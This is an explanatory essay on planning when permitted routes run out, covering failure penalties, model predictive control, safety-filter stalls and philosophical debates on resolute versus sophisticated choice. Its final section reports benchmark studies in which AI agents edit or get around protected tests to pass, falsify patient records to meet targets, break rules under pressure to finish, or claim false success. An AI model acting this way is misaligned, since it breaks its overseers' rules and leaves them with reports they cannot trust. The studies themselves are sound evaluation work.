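The agent gives up, at a penalty of D, whenever reaching the goal would cost at least D. Suppose that in the errand either remedy counts as the goal, the break-in is removed, and D is the worth of the weaker remedy. If that remedy is worth 4, J(S) = min{4, 3} = 3 and the agent goes to the clinic. If it is worth 2, J(S) = min{2, 3} = 2 and the agent gives up at home. Going to the pharmacy would cost 1 + D, more than giving up at home, so the agent never goes there.

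Kolobov and colleagues show that charging D only when the agent reaches a dead end can make a state with some chance of success count as worse than a hopeless one. Suppose D is 100, and the only action in some state costs 1.01, has a 1% chance of success, and otherwise leads to a dead end. The expected cost is 1.01 + 0.99 × 100 = 100.01, which is more than the 100 charged at a dead end. Letting the agent give up in any state for 100 avoids this.

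In the third situation, failure has an infinite cost. Climbers on Mount Everest can't avoid all risk of death, so if they assign death an infinite cost, every plan has an infinite expected cost and they can't compare plans that way. Kolobov and colleagues instead choose the plan with the highest probability of success and break ties by the expected cost of successful attempts. This works badly in the errand if only G counts. Without the break-in, every policy has a success probability of 0, and their definition treats all such policies as equal, so staying home ties with a pointless walk to the pharmacy.

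The size of a finite penalty, D, also affects how much risk the agent takes. In an example from Kolobov and colleagues, a risky action costs 1 and succeeds half the time, while a safe action costs 3 and always succeeds. When D is 4, both have an expected cost of 3. The safe action is better when D is above 4, and the risky one is better when D is between 2 and 4. Below 2, the agent should give up immediately. Kolobov and colleagues prove that any penalty above some threshold leads to the same choices as an infinite one. In their experiments, a penalty of 500 was high enough on all 21 test problems, and planning with it was at least ten times faster than planning with an infinite penalty.

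Penalizing failure doesn't replace the rule against forbidden actions. If failing to deliver the medicine carries a penalty of 1,000 and breaking in carries a penalty of only 50, the agent will break in. Before raising the failure penalty to keep an agent from sitting idle, a designer should make sure that the search excludes forbidden actions.

### Keeping a permitted plan available

Control engineers face a related problem in *model predictive control*, where a controller plans over a short horizon and replans after every step. Each plan may be permitted and still lead to a state where no permitted plan remains.

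Suppose a cart has just moved 3 squares in one step and can reduce its speed by only 1 square per step. It needs 3 more squares to stop, 2 on the next step and 1 on the step after. If there are only 2 free squares before a wall, a controller that plans one step ahead predicts no collision, because the cart can slow down and move 2 squares without touching the wall. On the following step the cart has to move at least 1 square, so it crashes.

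*Recursive feasibility* is the property that prevents this. *Parallel-Constraint Model Predictive Control* (2025) defines it as a guarantee that if the planning problem has a solution at the first step, it will have one at every later step. Designers can provide the guarantee by requiring every plan to end in a *control-invariant* set, from which some permitted action always leads back into the same set. The proof, which *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) outlines, constructs the next plan from the current one:

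1. The controller carries out the first action and drops it from the plan.
2. The remaining actions are still permitted, because the system is exactly where the plan predicted.
3. The old plan ends in the control-invariant set, so the controller can add one more permitted action that stays in the set.

The result is a permitted plan of the same length, and the same argument applies at the next step.

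For the cart, the resting states form a control-invariant set, so a controller that required every plan to end at rest would have braked sooner. But *Receding-Constraint Model Predictive Control using a Learned Approximate Control-Invariant Set* (2023) warns that using resting states this way can drastically reduce the range of situations the controller can handle. A cart that has just moved 3 squares needs three steps to come to rest, so a controller that plans only two steps ahead finds no permitted plan, even on an empty track. *Implementation of Linear Model Predictive Control* (2021) explains that a larger set would help, but such sets are very hard to calculate for complicated systems.

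In the errand, the agent can halt at the pharmacy without breaking a rule. The filtered agent therefore already has recursive feasibility, because nothing ever forces it to break in, yet it still gets stranded. A more useful requirement is that every plan must end either with a remedy delivered or in a state from which the agent can still permissibly deliver one. An agent that looks only one action ahead would then refuse to go to the pharmacy, because P doesn't meet this requirement, while C does.

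The agent could still stay home forever, since S also passes the test. Engineers deal with this by adding a progress condition. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* describes one that requires the cost of the remaining plan to fall at every step by at least the cost of that step. On the clinic trip, the remaining cost falls from 3 to 1 to 0. If waiting also has a cost, an agent that stays home violates the condition, because its remaining cost is still 3.

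These guarantees assume that the model is exact and the constraints don't change. If the clinic closes while the agent is on its way, there may be no permissible plan left. Some controllers then relax the requirement on where the plan must end and heavily penalize violations of it, so that later plans might meet it again. Relaxing the ban on break-ins in the same way would turn the ban into a penalty.

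### Safety filters that stall

A robot can also stop too early when a permitted route is right beside it. Many robots have a *nominal controller*, which steers toward a target, and a *safety filter*, which changes the controller's commands as little as possible to avoid collisions. For a simple robot that can move in any direction, the filter chooses the velocity u that solves:

minimise ‖u - k(x)‖², subject to ∇h(x) · u + α(h(x)) ≥ 0

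Here x is the robot's position and k(x) is the nominal controller's commanded velocity. The function h is positive in the safe region and zero at the edge of an obstacle, and ∇h points in the direction h rises fastest. The value α(h) is zero when h is zero and increases with h, so the robot has to approach the obstacle more slowly as it gets closer.

Suppose the target is at (0, 0), a round obstacle of radius 1 is centred at (3, 0), and the robot starts at (6, 0). The controller commands a velocity of (-x, -y), straight toward the target. As the robot nears the obstacle's edge at (4, 0), the command points directly into the obstacle, and the filter removes that part of it. Because the command has no sideways part, the robot stalls, even though the floor is open on both sides.

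Whether a small nudge frees the robot depends on the controller. If the controller corrects left-right distance with strength a and up-down distance with strength b, a small displacement y along the edge changes at the rate (4a - b)y. When a and b are both 1, the displacement grows and the robot slides around the obstacle, but if b is raised to 5, the displacement shrinks and the robot returns to where it stalled.

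In *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove that these filters can create unwanted resting points only on the boundary of the safe region. Some of these points attract nearby robots, as in the example with b equal to 5. In *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026) tuned the controller and the filter together, scoring simulated runs by how well they approached the target. This removed attracting resting points in some obstacle problems while keeping the robot in the safe region.

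Tuning can't always solve the problem. Mestres and colleagues give an example with a nonconvex obstacle where attracting stall points exist for every nominal controller that would otherwise reach the target. *Dynamic Safety in Complex Environments* (2025) calls deadlock a limitation of all safety filters that don't predict ahead. Engineers typically add a navigation layer that steers the robot away from places where it would get stuck.

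*The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock* (2022) finds that robots in a group can block each other, stalling when they are on the verge of violating a safety condition. It develops a method that provably gets them moving again and to their goals.

The stalled robot is easier to help than the agent at the pharmacy because it can still reach its target from where it is. But in both cases, the filter checks only the next action and doesn't search for another route.

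### Revising goals before acting

Abandoning a plan halfway can break a rule as well as waste effort. In *The Goal after Tomorrow*, Pardo and Straßer (2024) give the example of someone who wants to meet a friend at a party. Anyone who goes to a party ought to bring snacks, but the shops will have closed by the time this person arrives.

At home, the person's only goal is to meet the friend, and going straight to the party achieves it. The obligation to bring snacks becomes a goal only on arrival, when it is too late to buy any. Many agents revise their goals after finishing a plan or after each action, but neither helps here because the agent has to foresee the new goal before it leaves.

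Pardo and Straßer's planner does this by simulation:

1. It works out the agent's goals in the present state and finds a plan for them.
2. It simulates the plan and works out which goals the agent would have in the final state.
3. If the final state satisfies those goals, it accepts the plan. Otherwise it revises the plan or reports failure.

Going straight to the party fails in step 3, while buying snacks first and then going to the party passes.

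They compare six versions of this planner. One version keeps the first plan and adds to it, while another starts again from the beginning with the new goals. In a variant of the example, the person dislikes the idea of bringing snacks until they are at the party. The version that adds to its first plan gets stuck at the simulated party, while the one that starts again can plan to buy snacks before the party.

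A third version searches exhaustively for any final state that satisfies the goals the agent would have in that state. It always finds one if one is reachable, but it may ignore what the agent wants now. In another example, a person wants to work unless they are browsing the internet, in which case they want not to work. Browsing leads to a state where the person has everything they then want, so the planner may recommend it. An agent on the errand could stop too early in the same way if staying home made it lose interest in its neighbour. The designer can avoid this by evaluating every outcome according to the agent's values at the start.

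Pardo and Straßer also ask whether an ordinary planner could do the same job if the designer translated the norms into its language. They found translations for simple norms, but one of them needs 2^n extra actions for n norms, or about a million for 20 norms. For their own planners, they assume that every action has a known result and that the agent can see the whole state. They acknowledge that these planners still can't predict every violation and suggest that agents will need to switch between revising goals before acting and revising them along the way.

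### Combining the repairs

Applying the rule during the search and valuing partial success fix different faults. The table shows what the agent gets on the errand with either change, both, or neither.

| | Only the medicine counts | The weaker remedy counts too |
|---|---|---|
| A step filter blocks the break-in | -1 | -1 |
| The designer removes the break-in before the search | 0 | 1 |

Assigning the remedy some value makes no difference under the step filter, because the planner still ranks the medicine higher and sends the agent to the pharmacy. Removing the break-in saves the agent a wasted trip but gives it no reason to go to the clinic.

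Planning for partial success is an established field. *Fast Detection of Unsolvable Planning Instances Using Local Consistency* describes one form, oversubscribed planning, in which an agent that can't satisfy all its goals at once tries to satisfy as many as possible. Counting goals is too crude for the errand, because one satisfied goal always counts as better than none, so the agent would fetch the weaker remedy even if it were worth only 2. Soft goals avoid this, because the planner also subtracts the cost of the trip.

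The veto design needs a way to continue after a rejection, such as having the planner submit its next-best plan. If the checker also returns the reason for the rejection, the planner can discard every version of the break-in route at once.

A designer might also try to fix the filtered agent by extending the filter one step further ahead, for example by blocking any action that leads to a state where the agent can only halt. This would block the trip to the pharmacy, but it would also stop the agent from bringing back the remedy, because the errand ends at H. The filter would need information that H is worth reaching and P isn't, and it would then be simpler to recalculate the values with the rule included.

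### Asking for permission

An agent may also be able to change what is permissible. Suppose it can call the pharmacist from the pharmacy door and ask to be let in. Asking costs 1, and the pharmacist agrees half the time. Entering and delivering the medicine still cost 1 each, but with the pharmacist's consent, entering is no longer a break-in.

If the pharmacist agrees, the agent can gain 10 - 1 - 1 = 8. If the pharmacist refuses, it can only halt and gains 0. The value of being at the pharmacy is ½ × 8 + ½ × 0 - 1 = 3. Going there from home is worth 2, which is better than the clinic trip.

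It would be better still to phone from home, because the agent could then go to the clinic if the pharmacist refused.

| Course | If the pharmacist agrees | If the pharmacist refuses | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the clinic without asking | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ask at the pharmacy | 6 | -2 | 2 |
| Phone from home | 6 | 0 | 3 |

Asking at the pharmacy is better than the clinic trip only if the chance of agreement is above 3/8. If the agent phones from home instead, this threshold falls to 1/6, because the agent loses less from a refusal when it asks earlier.

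A planner that maximises the probability of success first, as Kolobov and colleagues propose for infinitely costly failures, would instead go straight to the clinic if either remedy counts as success. The clinic trip always succeeds, while asking at the pharmacy succeeds only half the time. Phoning from home also guarantees one of the remedies, but its total cost is 4 and the clinic trip's is 3. The planner would choose the clinic because this criterion doesn't account for the medicine being better than the weaker remedy.

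If the model gives every request a fresh 50% chance of success, the agent does best to keep asking until the pharmacist gives in. The value V of being at the pharmacy then satisfies V = ½ × 8 + ½ × V - 1, so V is 6, twice its value with a single request. The designer can prevent repeated asking by recording a refusal in the state and treating it as final.

The agent might also have a reason to lie. If claiming the neighbour is dying would raise the chance of agreement to 90%, asking at the pharmacy would be worth 5.2 on average, so the agent needs a rule against deception as well. It also has to ask someone with the authority to agree, since the neighbour can't give it permission to enter the pharmacy.

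### No permissible plan, or none found yet

Before an agent gives up on the medicine, it matters whether its planner has proved that no permissible plan exists or has only failed to find one. In the errand, a backward planner needs only two subgoals to prove that none exists, since no permissible action puts the medicine in the agent's hand. A forward planner has to generate all four states the agent can permissibly reach.

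Steinmetz (2022), in *Conflict-Driven Learning in AI Planning State-Space Search*, notes that deciding whether a state is a dead end is usually no easier than planning itself. Practical detectors therefore miss some dead ends, but the ones they identify are real.

Steinmetz shows how a planner can learn from dead ends. In his example, a rover has to collect rock samples from two areas and bring them to its base. It starts in the first area with enough battery for two moves, so it must collect the first sample before moving to the second area, then collect the second sample and go to the base. Leaving the first area without its sample is a dead end, although the rover can still move. When the search gets stuck, the planner derives a general reason for the failure, such as that a rover away from the base with an empty battery can't succeed. Three such reasons rule out 15 dead-end states that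 the search would otherwise have visited.

Planning software often distinguishes between proving that no plan exists and failing to find one. The tests for Fast Downward, a planning system, include a problem with no solution. To pass, A* must report the problem as unsolvable, while a hill-climbing search, which can miss plans, must report only that it found none. The system's *Exit Codes* documentation also lists separate codes for running out of time and running out of memory.

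Users can still misread the results. In the forum post *Newbe question about searches*, Trappmann (2021) described running a series of searches on one problem. Some reported "Completely explored state space -- no solution!" although later searches found plans. Trappmann concluded that the message probably applied only to the search method and settings used.

Sometimes a planner needs to prove that no plan exists. *Fast Detection of Unsolvable Planning Instances Using Local Consistency* notes that in penetration testing, which looks for ways to break into computer systems, a system counts as safe if no plan for intrusion exists. Failing to find a plan doesn't prove that there isn't one. Eriksson, Röger and Helmert developed certificates that let a separate program check a planner's proof that a problem has no solution. Such a proof still applies only to the model. If the designer left the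 pharmacy's night hatch out of the model of the errand, the planner could correctly prove that no permissible plan delivers the medicine, even though customers could buy it at the hatch.

When the planner has found no permissible way to get the medicine but hasn't proved that none exists, the agent can compare what it might gain by searching longer with what it would lose. Suppose it already has the clinic trip, worth 1, and thinks there is a 20% chance that more searching would reveal a permissible route worth 5. The expected gain is 0.2 × (5 − 1) = 0.8, so the agent should keep searching if it would lose less than that by doing so. Otherwise it should leave for the clinic.

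## Choosing a whole plan or choosing step by step

Someone plans to save for retirement, then each month prefers to spend the money on one more small treat. Each choice suits their preferences at the time, but together the choices lead to a retirement they never wanted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) calls cases like this *dynamic choice problems*. The proof that comparing whole paths and choosing step by step give the same result does not apply to these cases, because it assumes that the agent ranks outcomes the same way throughout.

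### The potential addict

In 1976 the economist Peter Hammond described an agent who is curious about an addictive drug. The agent can abstain or try the drug, and after trying it can quit or continue. At the start, the agent most wants to try the drug and then quit. But trying it will change what the agent wants, as these illustrative values show.

| Course | Value at the start | Value after trying the drug |
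|---|---|---|
| Abstain | 5 | 5 |
| Try it and quit | 8 | 8 |
| Try it and continue | 0 | 10 |

A *myopic* chooser, which some economists call naive, picks the path that looks best now and picks again at the next choice. It tries the drug because it expects to quit. Then it values quitting at 8 and continuing at 10, so it continues. That outcome is worth 0 by the values it started with.

A *sophisticated* chooser first predicts that it would continue after trying the drug, so it treats trying as worth 0, abstains, and gets 5. A *resolute* chooser plans to try the drug and then quit, sticks to the plan when the craving comes, and gets 8.

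Sophisticated choice resembles the Bellman calculation but uses two sets of values. Let u₁ be the agent's values at the start, u₂ its values after the first action, a the first action and b the second:

1. Predict the second action: b*(a) is the b that maximises u₂(a, b).
2. Choose the first action: a* is the a that maximises u₁(a, b*(a)).

If u₁ and u₂ are the same, this is ordinary value propagation, and all three choosers end up with the same value.

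The sophisticated chooser reasons backward, but a forward planner can reach the same answer by predicting its own later choice. It lists the three courses, rules out "try it and quit" because it predicts that it won't quit, and abstains. An agent that passes values backward using only u₁ fails to predict this, so it gives trying the drug a value of 8 and becomes addicted.

Changing tastes are harmless when they don't change a choice. If the craving raised the value of continuing only to 7, the agent would still quit, and all three choosers would get 8. Selden and Wei's *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* gives two sufficient conditions for naive and sophisticated choice to agree when a person with changing tastes plans their consumption of a single good over time. Under these conditions, the person never revises the plan and behaves like someone whose tastes don't change.

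### The case for resolute choice

Edward McClennen defended resolute choice in his 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*. He argued that a sophisticated chooser gives up a benefit that a resolute one can get. In the example, the sophisticated chooser loses 3 by abstaining. This is a loss by the agent's later preferences as well as its earlier ones, because even after trying the drug the agent would rank quitting above never having tried it.

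The comparison with the myopic chooser is less secure. The myopic chooser scores 0 by its starting values, but by its later values it scores 10, the highest of all. Someone who thinks the later values have equal authority could deny that it made a mistake.

A sophisticated chooser can sometimes recover part of the loss by committing itself in advance. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering toward them. The potential addict could leave a deposit worth 3 with a friend, who keeps it if the agent doesn't quit. Continuing would then be worth 7, so the agent would quit. If making the arrangement lowers the agent's payoff by 1, the agent ends with 7, which is better than abstaining but still worse than what the resolute chooser gets without any such arrangement.

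The main objection to resolute choice is that it requires the agent to act against its preference at the time. After trying the drug, the agent prefers continuing to quitting, and nothing forces it to quit. It tried the drug because it planned to quit afterward, but it isn't clear why that earlier plan should outweigh what the agent wants now.

Gregory Kavka's *toxin puzzle* makes the objection sharper. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. If you do intend to drink it, the money reaches your account in the morning. By the afternoon, drinking can gain you nothing. If you foresee this tonight, you will find it hard to form the intention.

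McClennen and the philosopher David Gauthier held that you should drink. In their view, a rational person deliberates in whatever way best serves his or her concerns, and someone who always picks the best remaining action doesn't get the million. Many philosophers find this conclusion unacceptable, because a useful disposition can still produce irrational acts. In an example from Derek Parfit, a robber threatens to shoot a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so the threats stop working. Taking the drug was sensible, but that doesn't make what he does under its influence rational.

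Bermúdez (2010) thinks resolute choice mixes two perspectives, that of someone assessing the agent's conduct as a whole and that of the agent deciding what to do. Resoluteness looks compelling from the first but can't guide action from the second. In the drug example, someone assessing the agent's conduct as a whole compares 8 with 5, while an agent who has already tried the drug chooses between 8 and 10.

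Michael Bratman offers a more limited defence, arguing that there is rational pressure to stick to a plan that has nothing wrong with it, and that a planner should consider how things will look when the plan is finished. Someone who keeps raiding their retirement savings will regret it, so they should stick to the plan. This test gives no clear answer for the potential addict, because an agent whose craving eventually passes will regret having continued, while one whose new tastes are permanent may never regret anything. In later work, Bratman suggested that there may be rational pressure to change the preference itself, in which case a resolute person wouldn't have to act against it.

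The dispute is more about the second choice than the first. A sophisticated chooser that could count on itself to quit would also try the drug, because it would predict an outcome of 8. McClennen's argument therefore gives an unreliable agent a reason to become reliable if it can, but no reason to act as though it already were.

### When preferences don't change

An agent can get into similar trouble with stable preferences. In Warren Quinn's puzzle of the self-torturer, a man wears a device that passes an electric current through his body, with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he can earn $10,000 by moving up one setting, but he can never permanently go back. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so he always prefers to move up. If he follows that preference every week, he ends up with $10 million and excruciating pain, and he would much rather have stayed at 0.

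No value table can represent his preferences, because each setting would need a higher number than the one before, yet setting 0 would need a higher number than setting 1,000. A resolute person could pick a stopping point in advance and keep to it. Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman argue that he doesn't need a plan to stop. One more second of browsing the web never makes a noticeable difference to someone taking a break from writing a memo, but they need to stop in time to finish it. They may stop at any reasonable point, even though one more second would be better at that moment.

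This reply suits the self-torturer because many stopping points are acceptable. The potential addict has only one chance to quit.

### Professor Procrastinate

Moral philosophers disagree about a case with the same structure. Jackson and Pargetter gave a well-known version in *Oughts, options, and actualism* (1986), building on an example that Holly Smith published in 1978 as Holly Goldman. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), a graduate student asks Professor Procrastinate to review a paper before a job talk.

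| What the professor does | What happens to the student | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts and writes the review | Gets a first-rate job offer | 8 |
| Declines | Gets mediocre comments from someone else and a second-rate offer | 5 |
| Accepts and doesn't write it | Gets no offer | 0 |

The professor can accept and write the review, but if she accepted, she would freely choose not to write it. Should she accept?

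*Possibilists* think she should accept, because a person ought to perform an action if it belongs to the best series of actions they can perform over the rest of their life. Accepting is part of the best series, which is worth 8. On this view, her expected failure is no excuse for declining, since she could avoid it. Kiesewetter's view of reasons for taking the means also implies that she should accept.

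*Actualists* think she should decline, because the outcome that would actually follow if she accepted is worth 0, while the outcome if she declined is worth 5.

Possibilism is closer to resolute choice, and actualism is closer to sophisticated choice. But McClennen's resolute choice is a way of choosing, while possibilism is a view about what someone ought to do, whether or not they will do it. If the professor accepts because possibilists say she should, and then doesn't write the review, she ends up with the same result as the myopic chooser.

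### Objections to possibilism

Following a possibilist obligation can lead to the worst outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry describes a version of the case in which a student who gets no job offer will commit suicide. Possibilists hold that the professor still ought to accept, even if it is certain that she won't write the review.

Possibilists reply that she has an unconditional obligation to accept and write, and a conditional obligation to decline given that she won't write. Her friends may have good reason to advise her to decline, but possibilists deny that this obligates her to decline. Fred Feldman gives the example of a child who always does the opposite of what people tell him. If hundreds of lives depend on his turning right, we shouldn't tell him to turn right, even though he ought to.

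Christopher Woodard tests the view on a nonmoral choice. Smith would benefit from buying a plane ticket and taking the flight, but he is afraid of flying and would never board, so buying the ticket seems foolish. Michael Zimmerman replies that what matters in both cases is what a person can control, and Smith can board the plane. His reply is consistent, but it implies that Smith ought to buy a ticket he will waste. The conditional advice, not to buy the ticket if he won't board, seems more useful to Smith.

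### Objections to actualism

Possibilists object that actualism excuses people too easily. The professor escapes an obligation to help the student just because she is disposed to behave badly. Actualism can even require wrongdoing. Suppose a murderer will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today, although he is able to kill nobody on either day. Since killing one person today leads to fewer deaths, an actualist who counts only outcomes must conclude that he ought to kill that person.

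Jackson and Pargetter can soften this result because they allow an agent to have several obligations, depending on which options we compare. In a passage quoted in *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009), they separate how to evaluate options from which options to consider. If we ask whether the professor ought to accept, we compare accepting with what she would do instead, and the answer is no. If we ask what she ought to do over the whole period, the options are complete courses of action, and the best is to accept and write. So she still fails an obligation if she declines, just as the murderer does if he kills anybody.

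But she can't both decline and accept, so it looks as though she is bound to do something wrong. *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) quotes Jackson and Pargetter's answer, which is that the professor ought to decline only because she wouldn't write the review after accepting. If she did accept and write it, she would no longer have an obligation to decline, so she can do everything she ought to do.

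The answer works, but it commits Jackson and Pargetter to saying that the professor ought to accept and write the review and also that she ought not to accept. They reject the principle that if someone ought to do two things together, they ought to do each of them. The answer also gives her little guidance when the student is waiting for a reply, because it doesn't settle which obligation she should act on. Other actualists, including Smith in her early work, avoid the conflict by evaluating only the actions immediately available and then working forward, so the professor's only obligation is to decline.

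### Portmore's securitism

Douglas Portmore's 2011 book *Commonsense Consequentialism* takes a position between the two, called *securitism*. On this view, an agent's options are the courses of action it can secure now, and it should take the best of them. Roughly, an agent can secure a course if it can form some intention now that would lead it to follow the course, without needing any attitudes it ought not to have.

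Whether the professor should accept then depends on why she would fail to write:

- If she wouldn't write the review whatever she intended today, accepting and writing isn't securable, so she should decline.
- If she would fail only because she would accept with the intention of breaking her promise, she could form an honest intention instead. If that intention would hold, accepting and writing is securable, and she should do it.

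An actualist who asks only what would happen if she accepted would tell her to decline in both cases. Portmore's distinction seems right, because in the second case she would be using her own present dishonesty as an excuse.

Critics object that securitism still excuses her in the first case. Jean-Paul Vessel's *Against Securitism, the New Breed of Actualism in Consequentialist Thought* (2015) classes the view as a new form of actualism. If her bad character puts a good course of action out of reach today, securitism removes her obligation to take it. It can also require terrible acts to prevent worse ones later.

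Securitists reply that a person should treat future choices they can't now control much as they treat other people's choices. Nobody thinks you should assume a borrower will repay a loan just because they could. But the comparison is imperfect, since the future choice will be your own. Jacob Ross imagines a woman of excellent character whom Satanists will kidnap and corrupt. Five years from now she will be able to avoid killing anyone, but no intention she forms today can secure anything better than killing one person. Under Portmore's theory, a course of action that includes that killing is permissible as of today, but the killing itself is forbidden when the time comes. Ross revises the theory to avoid this result.

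Cohen and Timmerman, in *Actualism, Possibilism, and the Nature of Consequentialism*, favour a hybrid view that uses one "ought" for what the professor could do and another for how she should respond to what she would do. Michael McKinsey had earlier proposed ranking obligations. On his account, the professor's primary obligation is to accept and write, and if she won't do that, her secondary obligation is to decline. The ranking lets us criticise her character and still give her usable advice.

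### An agent that knows it will refuse

An agent planning the medicine errand may know that it will refuse to break in when it reaches the pharmacy. If a side constraint forbids the break-in, the agent has no permissible way to finish the pharmacy route, so its best course is the clinic trip, worth 1. In that case the errand resembles the professor's case, because the agent could finish the route and won't, but it lacks a feature that PhilPapers' *Actualism and possibilism in ethics* says the disputed cases share, which is that doing the thing well is the best option.

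The positions therefore agree that the agent should start at the clinic. Possibilists choose it because the best course the agent can take within the rules starts there. Actualists reject the pharmacy because they predict that going there would end in a refusal and a value of -1. Securitists also exclude the pharmacy route, and would do so even if the agent could secure it by resolving to break in. A sophisticated chooser predicts the refusal and so avoids becoming stranded like the agent in the previous section.

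Resolute choice is safe here only if the agent applies the rule when it chooses the plan. An agent that adopts the plan worth 7 before considering the rule, and then sticks to that plan, will break in. Pollock's view that agents should choose plans instead of single actions needs the same safeguard.

The agreement also depends on the rule being a constraint. Suppose breaking in carries only a penalty of 3, so that the pharmacy route is worth 4, but the agent will still refuse at the door. A possibilist who goes by these values concludes that the agent ought to go to the pharmacy and break in, and treats the refusal as the mistake. An actualist still concludes that the agent ought to go to the clinic.

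Now suppose the pharmacy's night hatch is open, so the agent could permissibly buy and deliver the medicine, which would have a value of 5. But the agent knows that once it gets there, it will refuse to pay the price and halt, although paying would be better.

| Position | Only the break-in is available, and a constraint forbids it | The hatch is open, but the agent will balk |
|---|---|---|
| Possibilism | Go to the clinic | Go to the pharmacy and buy the medicine |
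| Actualism | Go to the clinic | Go to the clinic |
| Securitism, if deciding now to pay wouldn't last | Go to the clinic | Go to the clinic |
| Securitism, if deciding now to pay would last | Go to the clinic | Go to the pharmacy and buy the medicine |

The table shows actualism's verdict on the first step. Jackson and Pargetter would add that the agent ought to follow the whole hatch route. Under all the positions, an agent already at the hatch should pay.

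An agent that refuses to break into the pharmacy may look the same as one that refuses to pay, since both stand there and do nothing. A planner should expect either refusal if it will happen. But refusing to break in follows a rule the agent should keep, while refusing to pay is a fault that the agent or its designer has reason to correct.

Suppose the agent can prevent the second refusal by paying over the phone before it leaves, at an extra cost of 0.5. The hatch route is then worth 4.5. Actualists recommend the call, because without it the agent will actually achieve at most 1. Possibilists don't, because the agent could go to the hatch and pay there, which would be worth 5. Travis Timmerman and Philip Swenson raise a related problem with the example of Apathetic Andy, who will give money to charity tomorrow only if he spends tonight reading the philosopher Peter Singer. Possibilism permits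 him to play video games tonight because he could still give the money tomorrow, even though the charity will get nothing if he plays. A possibilist can again say that the agent ought to make the call *given* that it would otherwise refuse, and an agent that knows its own faults needs that conditional advice before it leaves home.

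## What AI agents do when permissible routes run out

A language-model agent uses a language model to choose actions, such as running a program or sending an email, and sees the result of each action before choosing the next. Since 2025, researchers have tested many such agents on tasks that they can't complete, or can't complete within the rules. The agents respond in four main ways. If the task were to bring the neighbour the medicine, an agent could:

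- *break the rule*, by breaking into the pharmacy
- *claim false success*, by reporting a delivery that never took place
- *stop with an accurate report*, by explaining that it has no permissible way to get the medicine
- *find a permissible alternative*, by bringing the weaker remedy and saying so

Different kinds of failure can overlap, since an agent that breaks in to get medicine might then report that it bought it. Researchers define failure differently, so failure rates from different studies don't measure the same thing.

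### When only a broken rule can succeed

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) made programming tasks impossible by changing the automatic tests that check an agent's code. In some tasks they replaced one expected answer with a wrong one, and in others they added a test that contradicted an existing one. They told the agents to follow the written specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if the tests were faulty. An agent could pass the tests only by breaking these instructions, so every pass counted as a failure.

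The study covered eight models. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, passed 76% of the realistic software tasks whose tests had one wrong answer and 54% of those with contradictory tests. It passed only 2.9% of the short, self-contained problems whose tests had one wrong answer. On short problems with contradictory tests, it passed 92% under loose instructions and 1% under the strictest. On the realistic tasks, stricter wording lowered its pass rate only from 66% to 54%.

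These rates leave out unsuccessful attempts. An agent that tries to get around the tests and fails scores the same as one that stops and explains the problem.

Zhang (2026), in *The Troy Moment*, gave seven of the realistic tasks to three newer models: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. None edited the protected tests in 46 ordinary runs, or in 104 runs where a message said that another agent had edited them. When a message falsely claimed that someone had authorised the edit, Sol edited the tests in 2 of 18 runs, Gemini in 1 of 14 and Fable in none of 20. These results are encouraging, but they don't show that the newer models would score near zero on ImpossibleBench, because Zhang counted only edits to the protected tests, while Zhong and colleagues counted every pass, however the agent achieved it.

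### Rules that stand in the way of a target

In other experiments, the agent can do part of the task honestly but can't reach the target that way. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025; the current version covers models from 2026) presents 40 such scenarios. In one, an agent must invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 patients in the database qualify. One agent falsified the records of the other 25.

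Four language models rated each run from 0 to 5, and a median rating of 3 or more counted as an intentional violation. Of the 12 models tested, xAI's Grok 4.20 had the highest violation rate, 62.8%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's was 43.8% and GPT-5.5's was 21.2%. Claude Opus 4.7 had no violations in 80 runs, but those runs covered only 40 scenarios, so the result is consistent with a true rate of nearly 9%.

Newer models weren't always better. Li and colleagues compared nine models with their predecessors and found that the rate was lower in five of the newer models and higher in four. Only two changes were clearly larger than chance would explain, and both were increases. The rate rose from 6.3% for GPT-5.1 to 21.2% for GPT-5.5, and from 40% for Grok 4.1 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20.

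In *Unfinished-Bench*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent's compliance with a rule depends on where it finds the rule and how hard the system pushes it to finish. They created 97 office scenarios, such as paying a grant that still lacks a required signature. The rule appeared either in the user's instructions or in an internal document. In half of the main comparison runs, the system told the agent not to stop until it had finished, and sent it back to work up to six times if it stopped early. Software checked whether the agent had changed something that the rule protected.

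The table shows the average violation rates for 12 open models, including several released since mid-2026.

| Where the rule appears | Without pressure to finish | With pressure to finish |
|---|---|---|
| The user's instructions | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| An internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

The averages combine very different rates across models. When the rule was in a document and there was no pressure, six models broke it in 50% to 66% of runs and the other six in 0.5% to 6.2%. Under pressure, the rates ranged from 1.0% for GLM 5.3 to 89.7% for gpt-oss-120b.

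The rise in rule-breaking under pressure looks more like what would happen if the models treated the rule as a penalty than as a side constraint, though they may not represent it as either. Li and colleagues recommend training agents to treat rules as limits on their options rather than as penalties.

### Pursuing goals that make no sense

Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *Just Do It!?*, studied what they call *blind goal-directedness* in agents that operate a desktop computer. They designed 90 tasks, split equally among requests that sound harmless but become harmful in context, ambiguous requests, and contradictory or infeasible requests. One task asks the agent to protect confidential files by giving everyone access to them.

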